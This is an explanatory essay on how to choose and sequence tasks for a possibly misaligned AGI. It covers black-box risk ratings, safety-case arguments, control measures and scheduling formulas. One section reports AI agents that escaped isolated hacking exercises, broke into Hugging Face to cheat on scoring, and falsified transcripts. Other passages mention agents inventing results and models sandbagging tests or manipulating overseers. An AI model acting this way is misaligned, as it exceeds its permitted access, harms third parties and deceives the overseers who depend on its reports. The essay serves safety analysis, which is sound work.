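# In what order to use an AGI that may be misaligned: choosing and sequencing tasks to keep total catastrophic risk low

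## The question and why the order matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Suppose a company has built one and its staff have spent some weeks asking it test questions. Its code runs, its explanations are clear, and its ideas for making AI safer are sensible. The staff can't tell from these answers whether the system's aims match their own, but they now have to choose its first ten tasks. The candidates are making an existing program faster without changing what it does, proving a mathematical conjecture, finding faults in the company's software, writing a small program that checks the system's own output, research on AI safety, vaccine design, protecting hospitals and power grids against hackers, advising the board about competitors, running a laboratory by remote control, and designing the next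 AI system.

If the system has aims of its own, it can probably do less harm with a faster sorting routine than with a laboratory. Some tasks would also reduce risk, since a good checking program would make several of the others less dangerous and good vaccines would reduce a danger that has nothing to do with the system. The company therefore has to put the tasks in order, not just approve or reject each one, and it may decide never to assign some of them.

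A system is *aligned* if it pursues the aims its users intend, in both tested and untested situations, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else. The company's system is *possibly unaligned*, meaning that it behaves helpfully but may have aims its users would reject. It is also a *black box*, because people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot work out its aims from its internal workings. A *use* is one kind of task together with the access and the form of output that people allow the system. In fault-finding, for example, letting the system only highlight suspicious lines of code is one use, and letting it explain itself at length and edit the files is another, riskier one. A use's *own risk* is the chance that the use itself leads to catastrophe.

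*Catastrophic risk* here means the chance of a disaster for all of humanity, such as the death of most people or a permanent loss of human control. Misalignment could lead to such a disaster if the AI seeks power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) sums up the basic worry that AI agents of this kind would have great power, and that an agent with flawed goals may, unless something prevents it, stand to gain from taking control away from people. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off.

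More testing may not settle the matter for the company. Developers who see bad behaviour train against it, and the training may teach the system to avoid bad behaviour only where people would notice. Good behaviour under supervision is therefore poor evidence of how the system would behave unsupervised. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who judged his daughters by how they spoke to him while he still had a kingdom to give away.

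### Barstad's question

Most alignment research deals with how to make a system share human aims before or while it becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at nearly everything. Tor Økland Barstad, who describes himself as a hobbyist in the field, considered a later stage, when the superintelligent system already exists and nobody knows whether the attempt to align it worked. In a series of essays he was drafting in 2022, he asked which uses of such a system, in which order, would minimise total risk. He did not claim to have the answer, but he claimed that people could do much of the analysis in advance, without knowing how the system would work inside.

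Whatever goes on inside an AGI, the people running it choose what information it receives, what they ask of it, and how freely it can answer. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (Barstad, 2022) describes a scale with two exaggerated ends. At one end, people connect the system to the internet, and at the other, they give it only multiplication questions and let it answer only yes or no. People can see that these uses differ in danger without understanding the system's inner workings. It is much less clear whether they can rank the many uses in between the same way.

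His scenario rests on several assumptions, and they matter for what follows:

- The system is superintelligent, and its developers know it. This sets aside a system that hides its abilities, though Barstad grants that one might.
- It is a black box.
- It appears fully cooperative. It understands what people want, offers valuable ideas about alignment, writes readable code on request and does not dodge questions.
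- It stays within the computers its developers have confined it to. Barstad adopts this for the sake of argument and says openly that it may fail.

It is reasonable to assume that the AGI will appear cooperative even if it is misaligned. A misaligned system that gains by seeming aligned would also produce answers that look right, and developers who spot a flaw will keep adjusting the system until they no longer see any. The appearance is therefore weak evidence about the system's aims, but it does give the developers some leverage. Where only a real solution can pass for a solution, a system that gains by looking helpful has to deliver one. Barstad's example is the proof of a mathematical conjecture, which is much harder to fake than most things. His further proposals build on this by obtaining programs that people can inspect and then using those programs to check more.

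One objection is that a superintelligence would already have to be aligned to want to help with alignment, and that otherwise the developers would be building its successor for it. I see no reply to this in the scenario where people cannot tell a good answer from a convincing fake, because the developers would then be trusting the AI they set out not to trust.

 

The objection is much weaker for tasks where a mechanical check would expose a faked answer, because the check can show whether the answer is right without anyone having to trust the system's motives. Much of the disagreement over Barstad's approach is about how many useful tasks can be checked this way.

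Barstad estimates that if people follow his outline faithfully, the remaining risk would be above zero but "way less than 50%". He gives no calculation for this figure. The essay is a dialogue with an imaginary sceptical friend, who makes the best objection to the outline. The friend argues that combining many techniques that each help a little does not show that the whole process is safe, and that added complications can make things worse. Asking about total risk at least makes this problem explicit, because it requires judging a plan by the combined risk of all its steps.

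Aligning an AGI before using it is the better course, but Barstad's series page, *AGI-assisted Alignment*, gives two reasons to plan for using one that may be misaligned. Alignment may remain unsolved when the first superintelligent system arrives, and even developers who believe they have solved it could benefit from extra layers of assurance.

Others had touched on the question before Barstad, who quotes Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses an oracle, a system that only answers questions. He remarks that the choice and order of the questions, and how people spread the answers, could matter greatly, but he does not develop the point. Omohundro compares developing autonomous technology to building a stone arch over a wooden frame, which builders remove once the arch can stand. Early systems with proofs of safety would similarly help to construct stronger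 and less limited ones.

How much the order matters also depends on how suddenly dangerous systems arrive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects AI systems to speed up alignment research greatly before they become catastrophically dangerous. If he is right, developers can do much of the safety work with weaker systems. Barstad's intuitions are closer to those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a faster jump. This is partly why Barstad studies how to get help from a system that is already dangerous. Developers already use AI systems for programming and for supervised parts of research, so some of the company's ten tasks resemble ordinary practice, but Barstad's confined superintelligence is still hypothetical.

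### The deployment problem

Barstad's scenario is mainly about one developer. His imaginary friend points out that another team will sooner or later build AGI and be less scrupulous, but the dialogue soon moves on. Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser focus on that other team. Karnofsky's *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022) describes what they call the "AI deployment problem". A developer has to decide when to finish a powerful system and what to do with it, although it can't be sure that the system is safe or how soon its rivals will release theirs. His *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) presents this problem alongside the alignment problem, which is how to build systems that perform as intended and so avoid a world run by misaligned AI.

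In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) works through the problem with an invented company, Magma. Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year, for example systems that could automate everything people do to advance science and technology. It has more than six months but less than two years before there is much chance that someone else deploys something comparable. Karnofsky describes Magma as choosing between two risks. *Action risk* is the chance that Magma's own system turns out to have unintended goals and takes control. *Inaction risk* is the chance that Magma holds back and a less careful developer causes the same disaster.

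In principle, a developer should deploy its system when the risks of not deploying are greater than the risks of deploying. In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Karnofsky concedes that the information needed to compare these risks is hard to get, and that a developer will easily persuade itself that its own system is the safer one. He does not rule out that Magma should knowingly take a real risk of deploying a catastrophically misaligned system because others are about to deploy worse ones, but he treats this as a last resort.

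The two framings correct each other. Karnofsky's includes the risk of waiting. Every month in which the company does nothing carries some *background hazard*, the chance of catastrophe from everything other than the system's present use, such as rival AI projects, pandemics or war. Barstad's separates deployment into different uses, so a company can hold back on one without holding back on all of them. For example, it can have its system prove theorems before it is ready to let the system run a laboratory.

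They also differ over what a developer may do with the system before anyone trusts it. In Karnofsky's sequence, Magma first tries to make a system both powerful and reliably aligned, then uses it widely to protect the world against other people's systems. Barstad asks how much useful work a developer can get from the system while its alignment is still in doubt.

### When order makes no difference, and when it does

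The order of tasks doesn't affect the total risk if each task's risk is fixed and independent of the others, and the company must run them all. For example, if three tasks have individual risks of 1%, 2% and 5%, the chance of getting through all three without a catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 92.2%, so the total risk is about 7.8%. Multiplying in a different order gives the same result. The order starts to matter when these assumptions fail, which can happen in three ways.

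**An early use can make later ones safer.** Suppose the 1% use is writing a checking program that halves the risk of every later use. If the company writes the program first, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.975, so total risk falls to about 4.4%. If it writes the program last, total risk stays at 7.8%, even though the tasks are the same. Barstad hopes for a similar feedback loop, in which programs that people have verified widen the range of programs they can verify next. But a checking program with a hidden flaw could make later uses more dangerous by giving people false confidence in all the work that relies on it, so the company should take more care over an early tool than the tool's own risk alone would suggest.

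**An early use can reduce danger from other sources sooner.** Suppose the background hazard is 1% a month and better computer security would halve it. Doing that work six months earlier then removes roughly three percentage points of risk. This consideration often conflicts with the previous one, because the uses that most reduce the risk from pandemics or hostile AI projects tend to need more access to the world than proving a theorem does.

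*"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates three reasons for wanting a risky technology to come later. If the only concern is that certain protective developments come first, it makes no difference whether the technology arrives in five years or fifty, provided the protections are equally likely to precede it. A reader of the essay gives the example that cheap benchtop DNA printers should come after decent screening of what people print. For the company, a year with the system switched off helps only if something protective happens during that year, and the background hazard continues in the meantime. The essay also notes that relying on order has a drawback, because people must name the protective developments beforehand. Extra time is a less targeted protection but a more robust one, since it leaves room for safeguards that nobody had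 listed.

**An early use can yield evidence about the system.** Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system is misaligned. If a misaligned system ran the laboratory, it would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time, while an aligned system would run it safely, so the risk is 20%. If a harmless earlier task would expose a misaligned system one time in four, and the company would then cancel the laboratory work, the risk drops to 15%.

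The order of tasks affects total risk only if the company is willing to cancel some of them. A company that will run every task regardless faces the same total risk in every order, even though the risks share a cause, since a misaligned system makes many uses dangerous at once. Whether the system is aligned or misaligned, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is found by multiplying the chances of getting through each task safely, and the product is the same in any order.

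A bad result can also be more informative than a good one. The company would learn much more from one answer plainly designed to deceive it than from a hundred honest proofs, because a misaligned system waiting for a better opportunity would supply honest proofs too.

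## Rating the danger of a use without knowing how the system works

Barstad's scale runs from answering yes-or-no questions about multiplication to having an internet connection or designing machinery that people then build. The two ends differ in several ways. Anyone can check a multiplication with a calculator, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Machinery may involve thousands of design choices that no engineer fully understands, and it affects the world as soon as someone switches it on. Most of the company's ten tasks are close to the safe end in some ways and the dangerous end in others. For example, people can test a vaccine design before using it, but a bad one could do enormous damage.

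The company can rate these differences one at a time through *black-box analysis*, which uses only what goes into the system, what comes out and what people do with it. Because nobody knows the system's aims, the rater should assume that it is very capable and looking for a way to cause harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan for the AI company Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly design one line of defence as if the AI system were an untrusted insider.

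### Six features to rate

*Output freedom* is the number of different messages the system could send over the whole use. One yes-or-no answer allows two messages, twenty allow about a million, and marking five lines in a file of a thousand allows about eight trillion. Some forms of output also allow more freedom than they seem to. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, Barstad suggests that a system looking for faults could show sample inputs that make a program misbehave, instead of explaining itself in text. His imaginary friend replies that a sample input can be text. Free-form explanation is among the most dangerous forms of output because the system can use it to persuade people.

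*Checkability* is how reliably people or programs can tell a good output from a bad one. A program can check every step of a formal proof, but nobody can fully check a five-year business strategy until the five years are over. A check that catches accidents may still miss sabotage. If a program gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs by mistake, a thousand random tests will almost certainly expose it. If its author hid a flaw that only one input in a billion triggers, the same tests have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. Shah and colleagues therefore expect ordinary testing to work well against mistakes, where there is no adversary, and plan separate defences against misalignment.

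The rater also needs to consider whether people can check an output before it has an effect. A rewritten program can sit unused for weeks while people examine it. If the system controls a robot arm directly, the arm has already moved by the time anyone reads the log. Advice is closer to the robot arm than it seems, since it can influence people while they are still judging whether it is sound.

*Reach* covers the tools, accounts, networks and other AI systems that the system can access, directly or indirectly. A system that rewrites a sorting routine on a computer with no network connection has very little reach, while one with administrator rights over the company's servers has a lot. If the system can use an internal service that has its own internet connection, the rater should count the internet as within reach.

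The *worst result* of a use can vary in how large and how reversible it is. The spread of a pathogen can't be undone in the way that a journal can retract a false theorem. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators accept only very low probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. They take the idea from civil aviation, where the international authority uses a matrix of five levels of likelihood and five levels of severity.

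Finally, uses differ in the *information* about the world that people must give the system. The system needs some definitions to prove a theorem about prime numbers, but to advise the board it needs the company's finances, its competitors' plans and some idea of the board members' views, all of which would help it to manipulate the board. A system trained on much of the internet already has a lot of information, so withholding a fact helps only if the system couldn't infer it.

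### Combining the ratings

Adding up the six ratings would be simple but misleading. Suppose the system can send a laboratory only two commands, and one of them releases a pathogen. Its output freedom is as low as it can be, and the use is still extremely dangerous. A better procedure follows the route by which harm would have to happen:

1. Write down the exact task, the access, the form of the output, the number of copies running and the people who will read the results.
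2. Rate output freedom, information and reach as low, medium or high danger. Then work out the worst result that a very capable, hostile system could bring about within those limits, and rate that too.
3. Start the overall rating at the level of the worst result. Lower it by one level if a check comes before the output takes effect and would catch most deliberate faults.
4. Rate the use again on the assumption that its most important safeguard has failed.
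5. Have a second person rate the use independently, and keep the higher rating until evidence settles the difference.

The table applies this to eight uses. Its ratings are rough judgements. "High" always means more dangerous, so a high rating for checking means the output is hard to check. The ratings are based on Barstad's assumption that the system stays inside its computers, except in the last column for the hacking exercises, because that use gives the system hacking tools and relies on isolation to keep them harmless.

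| Use | Output freedom | Information | Reach | Checking | Timing | Worst result | Overall | If the main safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a conjecture, where people see only a checking program's verdict | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Highlighting suspicious lines of code | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Hacking exercises on an isolated computer | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Low | Low | High |
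| Writing a program that checks other output | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Designing a vaccine that people make and test | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Proposing AI safety research | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | High | High | High |
| Advising the board about competitors | High | High | Low | High | High | High | High | High |
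| Running a laboratory by remote control | High | High | High | Medium | High | High | High | High |

The rating for the hacking exercises changes most between the last two columns. Their low rating depends entirely on one safeguard, and nothing else about the exercises would limit the damage if that safeguard failed.

Two careful raters would disagree about several rows. For the checking program, one might argue that people can demand short, readable code and test it for months. The other might reply that a superhuman programmer could hide a flaw in readable code, and that every later use would inherit it. Safety research proposals do nothing by themselves, so one rater could call their worst result medium, while the other expects the company to build its next system on them. The raters might also disagree about whether clinical trials would expose a vaccine harm designed to appear late.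 A rater who thinks board members are hard to manipulate would rate the advice medium.

Separate ratings show the source of such a disagreement and sometimes how to resolve it. If the two raters disagree only about checking, the company can plant known flaws in some programs and see how many its reviewers find. This test would give only a lower limit on what reviewers miss, because the people planting the flaws may be less inventive than the system.

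Raters can also approve something that they don't understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that whoever approves a system should first show that they can explain the case for it, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They worked out tests for a hypothetical robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, but they haven't yet tried the tests on anyone. Outside raters also depend on what the company shows them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

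### Arguments that a use is safe

A low rating needs a reason behind it. Developers increasingly set out such reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues divide the possible arguments into four kinds, and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is a baby. The developer argues that the system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A *red team*, meaning people who play the attacker, lists ways to cause one and designs harmless tasks that need the same skills. The developer then shows that the system fails these tasks even after training on them.
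- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The system could do harm if it were free, but restrictions would stop it. The red team looks for ways around the restrictions.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber doesn't steal. The system could do harm but reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** the head of a security firm says that the diamond is safe. The developer relies on the judgement of another AI system that it has good reason to believe.

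Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems become more powerful. They rated examples of these arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. No example got the highest rating on all three.

Later work has mostly kept these categories and studied their limits. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that only inability arguments have well-established methods, and that nobody had yet tested the other three under real conditions. The stakes will probably be higher by the time developers need those three. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tries to strengthen the arguments with methods from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, using deceptive alignment as a case study. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026)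 regroups the categories, so that "intrinsic" arguments cover both a system that can't cause serious harm and one whose training makes it refuse harmful requests. This grouping is unhelpful for black-box analysis because only the refusal depends on the system's aims.

Inability arguments are the first to fail when nobody knows how capable the system is. A system may deliberately do badly on a test, and the test may be too easy to measure it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, ran into the second problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated how long a task, in human working time, the model can complete half the time. The estimate was at least 16 hours, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55, but only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Other measures also have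 gaps. OpenAI has proposed limits on capability based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

Only some control arguments still hold for a highly capable system. Many depend on a red team that is about as good as the system at finding ways around the restrictions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge the red team's advantages, such as private knowledge of the safeguards and repeated attempts, but doubt that it could keep up with a system whose work is beyond human ability. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) puts the limit lower, at systems comparable to human experts, at least for the danger that a system manipulates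 people. Other restrictions don't depend on outwitting the system. If only a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" can leave the computer, even a brilliant system can't send out a persuasive essay. This restriction holds whatever the system's abilities, as long as the checking program and the computer work as intended.

Trustworthiness arguments don't require a limit on the system's capability, but they do require evidence about its aims. Good behaviour in tests provides very little of that evidence, and what it does provide may not apply to the next version. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a report that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest about its own actions than the previous model and more likely to act without permission.

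Deferring to an AI adviser means people have to trust the adviser instead, which gains the company almost nothing if the adviser is another copy of the same system. So when neither the system's capability nor its aims are known, the best available arguments are control arguments for narrow uses, and these support the uses at the top of the table much better than those at the bottom.

### Tests that reached the outside world

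In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. To pass an exercise, a model had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. This was planned as the low-rated use in the table, an exercise on isolated computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that *agents*, copies of a model that carry out long tasks on their own, got onto the internet without permission. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained login credentials and some private data.

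Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident on OpenAI's premises. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercise was scored so that they could cheat. That aim is much narrower than the takeover Barstad and Karnofsky worry about, but it still led the agents into another company's computers.

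OpenAI's case was the largest of several. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving test environments or inventing results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks.

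Calling the July exercises a test did not make them safer. If anything, it made them more dangerous, because OpenAI wanted to see what the models could do and so ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Clymer and colleagues had already counted testing a system in a less secure environment as a form of deployment. The danger depended on what the agents could reach, which was more than OpenAI had approved. They were allowed to use a shared internal service, and that service could reach the internet. A rater who listed only the agents' permissions, and not what each permitted service could reach, would have rated their reach low when it was high. The number of agents also mattered. Together they achieved things that a single agent probably could not have, so a rater who assessed one agent and assumed that the other 1,199 added nothing would have missed part of the danger.

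Access explains only part of the incident. Before July, 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. None of the six features covers this, so a rater should also ask whether the system can complete the task by permitted means, and whether it can stop and report failure without being worse off.

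The incident also tests the argument that people would stop a system in time. According to Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026), METR had judged that agents of February and March 2026 could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. The July attack doesn't contradict this, because it involved newer models and for most of the time nobody was conducting such an investigation. Agents first got onto the internet on 26 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed some of this activity within days. The people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant it was, and the tests resumed. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised access. Once OpenAI looked, it connected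 the activity to Hugging Face within a day. A control argument therefore needs evidence that the activity is visible and that somebody will look for it and act on what they find.

Even the records of what happened were not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, because they did not have time to read everything by hand. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected them, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). By trusting the model's analysis, the investigators were in effect making a deference argument, and their inability to rule out lies is the expected weakness of such an argument.

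OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards and has since moved closer to rating each use by its access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company judges at each stage whether the protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access. OpenAI no longer relies on isolation alone, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*) and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its method still requires an estimate of the model's capabilities, which is the part most likely to be wrong for a system like the one in Barstad's scenario.

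### Can a narrow channel be safe?

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to ranking uses by their danger. In a passage that Barstad quotes, he argues that a sufficiently capable system could easily gain overwhelming power through any "medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence", and would then no longer need human infrastructure. Bandwidth here is the amount of information the channel carries. If people read the system's explanations or run its code, its output affects what happens outside the computer. If the system can predict those effects far better than its readers can, it could choose outputs that advance its own goals. On this view, many of the uses in the table would each be enough for such a system to take over.

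Barstad grants that every use lets the system affect the world, and that even a highlighted line of code directs people's attention. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, he proposes restricting the system's answers, choosing tasks that are hard to fake, and having other AI systems, and where possible people, write the same code separately so that developers can compare the results. Developers can also track which changes came from the system's suggestions and what their programs would have done without them. Each measure leaves some risk, but he expects them to be much stronger together.

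A reader of Barstad's essay points out that a person or program has to keep the output within its limits, and that a superintelligent system might exploit a flaw in that person or program. The reader concludes that limited output makes disaster less likely but doesn't rule it out, and that people should stack many such measures in the right way.

Stacking measures helps more when they fail for different reasons. If three checks each miss 10% of sabotage attempts independently, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all of them. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw through which sabotage always passes, the overall chance of failure is at least 5%, however good each check looks by itself. A capable adversary would look for such a flaw. Three AI systems with the same training data may well share one, so Barstad's proposal works best when the systems he compares have different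 designs and makers.

The disagreement also depends on what counts as medium bandwidth, which the passage doesn't quantify. If a few hundred bits are enough to be dangerous, even highlighting faults in a large program is too risky, and very little useful work remains. If the system would need long, free-form exchanges with people to do harm, the company can get a lot of useful work done before taking that risk. Nobody can measure the threshold without a system of this kind, and it would probably fall as the system became more capable or learned more about its readers. The company therefore has reason to start with uses where the system can send only a few possible messages and its output can be checked mechanically, and to rate each increase in output freedom as a new use.

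## Calculating an order

The ratings separate safer uses from more dangerous ones, but the company can't plan its work from them alone. Highlighting faults in code and running hacking exercises were both rated low risk, so the company still has to choose which to do first. Writing a checking program was rated medium, so the company has to decide whether the program is worth the risk. It needs numbers to make both decisions, because they depend on how each use changes later risks.

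The numbers in the examples are invented because nobody has measured real ones. The ordering rules come from research on factory scheduling and product testing. No published work seems to apply them to the uses of an AGI, so they have no track record there. The closest work is *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), which compares the danger of building superintelligence soon with the danger of waiting, but does not divide the superintelligence's deployment into separate uses.

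### Own risk and carry-over

Suppose the company can describe each use by its own risk, *d*, in percentage points, and its *carry-over factor*, *m*, the number by which the completed use multiplies the risk of every later use. A checking program that halves later risks has an *m* of 0.5. A use that doesn't change later risks has an *m* of 1, and one that teaches the system how to manipulate its overseers might have an *m* of 1.5.

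The company wants the AGI to design its successor in the end. This final step has a risk of 20 points if nothing comes before it. Three uses could prepare for it:

| Use | Own risk *d* | Carry-over factor *m* |
|---|---|---|
| A: highlighting faults in the company's software | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B: writing a program that checks the system's output | 1 | 0.4 |
| C: devising tests to run on AI systems | 0.5 | 0.9 |

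In the order A-B-C, A carries its full risk of 0.1. B benefits from A, so its risk falls to 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. C benefits from both, and its risk falls to 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.16. The final step benefits from all three and falls from 20 to 5.76. The sum is 6.82 points. (Adding risks overstates the total slightly. Multiplying the chances of getting through each step safely gives 6.76.) In symbols, for uses 1 to *n* followed by a final step with risk *R*:

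total risk = d₁ + m₁d₂ + m₁m₂d₃ + … + m₁m₂⋯mₙR

The last term is the same in every order. The other terms are not, and the order C-B-A comes to 7.20.

The company can find the best order without trying them all. Take two neighbours in the list, *i* and *j*, and swap them. The uses before them don't notice the difference, and the uses after them have both *i* and *j* behind them either way. Only the pair's own contribution changes. It is dᵢ + mᵢdⱼ if *i* goes first and dⱼ + mⱼdᵢ if *j* does, multiplied in both cases by the factors of everything earlier. So *i* should go first when

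dᵢ + mᵢdⱼ < dⱼ + mⱼdᵢ

and if both factors are below 1, this rearranges to

dᵢ/(1 − mᵢ) < dⱼ/(1 − mⱼ).

Repeated swaps sort the whole list, so the company should run the uses in order of *d*/(1 − *m*), smallest first. This ratio is a use's own risk per unit of protection it provides. It is 0.5 for A, 1.67 for B and 5 for C, so the best order is A-B-C.

The same ratio appears in product testing. *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, by Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar, describes a manufactured item that has to pass every test at its final inspection. Testing stops at the first failure, so the factory pays for a later test only if the item passed all the earlier ones. If each test has a cost *c* and a chance *q* that the item passes, the expected cost has the same form as the total above, and running the tests in increasing order of *c*/(1 − *q*) minimizes it. According to *Time-critical testing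 and search problems*, by Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), Mitten and Boothroyd each found this rule in 1960, and Kadane found it again in 1969, all in different contexts. Only the arithmetic applies to the company, because the factory saves money when an item fails early, whereas the company reduces risk when an early tool works.

Order turns out to matter rather little in this example. The best and worst orders of A, B and C differ by less than 0.4 points. Which uses come before the final step at all matters far more:

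| Uses before the final step | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| A only | 16.1 |
| B only | 9.0 |
| A, then B | 7.3 |
| A, then B, then C | 6.82 |

A company would gain more from checking its estimate of B's factor than from spending weeks debating whether to do A before B. If the factor is 0.8 instead of 0.4, the total for A-B-C rises from 6.82 to 12.74.

### Whether to run a use at all

Let *R* now stand for all the risk still to come at the point where the company could insert a use. If it leaves the use out, it faces *R*. If it runs the use, it faces *d* + *mR*. On safety grounds the use is therefore worth running only if *d* + *mR* is less than *R*, which means

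d/(1 − m) < R.

So the company can use the same ratio to rank the uses and to decide when to stop adding them. Tools already in place reduce *d* and *R* in the same proportion, so they don't affect the comparison.

C's ratio is 5, well below the final step's risk of 20 points, and running C lowers the total risk by 0.48 points. If the final step's risk were only 4 points, running C would raise the total slightly, from 2.18 to 2.21 points.

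A use that protects nothing, such as advising the board about competitors, fails this test however small its own risk is. If the company still wants the advice for commercial reasons, that advice should come after every use that makes it safer. This applies even more strongly to a use whose factor is above 1.

Under this test, preparation is worth its risk only if something more dangerous follows. A company that does not intend to build a successor, and plans only a few low-risk uses, has little reason to accept a full point of risk for the checking program. A company that does run B then has a motive to take the final step, because otherwise it took B's risk for nothing. It should resist that motive, since B's risk is already in the past and cancelling the final step still avoids all the remaining risk.

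### Time and the background hazard

None of this accounts for how long the uses last. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes *state risks* from *step risks*. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, unless somebody can deflect it. A step risk comes from a change to a new situation and does not generally depend on how long the change takes.

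In the company's plan, each task's own risk is a step risk, and the background hazard acts as a state risk that accumulates every month. The fit is imperfect because a rival's launch of a dangerous AI system is a step for the rival. But the company doesn't control the launch date, so from its point of view the danger resembles a monthly hazard.

Suppose the background hazard is 0.5 points a month and two uses would reduce it. X takes two months and lowers the hazard by 0.1 once finished. Y takes six months and lowers it by 0.2. If X goes first, the company spends two months at 0.5 and six at 0.4, for a total of 3.4 points. If Y goes first, it spends six months at 0.5 and two at 0.3, for a total of 3.6. X should go first because it removes more hazard per month of work, even though Y removes more overall.

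Swapping neighbouring tasks gives the general rule here too. If X goes first, its reduction is already in force while Y is being done, which avoids risk equal to the hazard X removes times Y's duration. If Y goes first, the risk avoided is the hazard Y removes times X's duration. X should therefore go first if it removes more hazard per month of work than Y does. On a graph of hazard against time, the background risk is the area under a descending staircase, and doing the tasks with the largest reduction per month first makes that area as small as possible.

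Wayne Smith (1956) gave this rule in *Various optimizers for single‐stage production* for ordering jobs on a single machine when each unfinished job costs a certain amount per day. Lawler, Queyranne and colleagues (2020), in *Elements of Scheduling*, prove it by the same swapping of neighbours and count Smith's paper among the first in scheduling theory.

The company's estimates will be wrong, so it matters how badly the rule does when they are. *The Exact Robustness of Smith's Rule with Predicted Processing Times* (Ayalon and Cohen, 2026) studies jobs that take up to α times as long as expected. On one machine, the order based on the estimates gives a weighted sum of completion times at most √α times that of the best order, and no fixed procedure can guarantee a smaller factor. If some uses take four times as long as planned and others finish on time, the part of the background risk that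 the company could influence is at most twice what it would be under the best order.

Their result assumes that the company knows how much hazard each use removes, which is probably harder to estimate than how long the use takes. However, durations and hazards have symmetric roles in the sum. An exercise in Lawler and colleagues has the reader swap each job's duration with its cost per day and reverse the sequence, which leaves the total unchanged. The √α limit therefore also holds if the company knows the durations but misjudges the hazards by up to a factor of α. This doesn't show that the limit holds when both are wrong.

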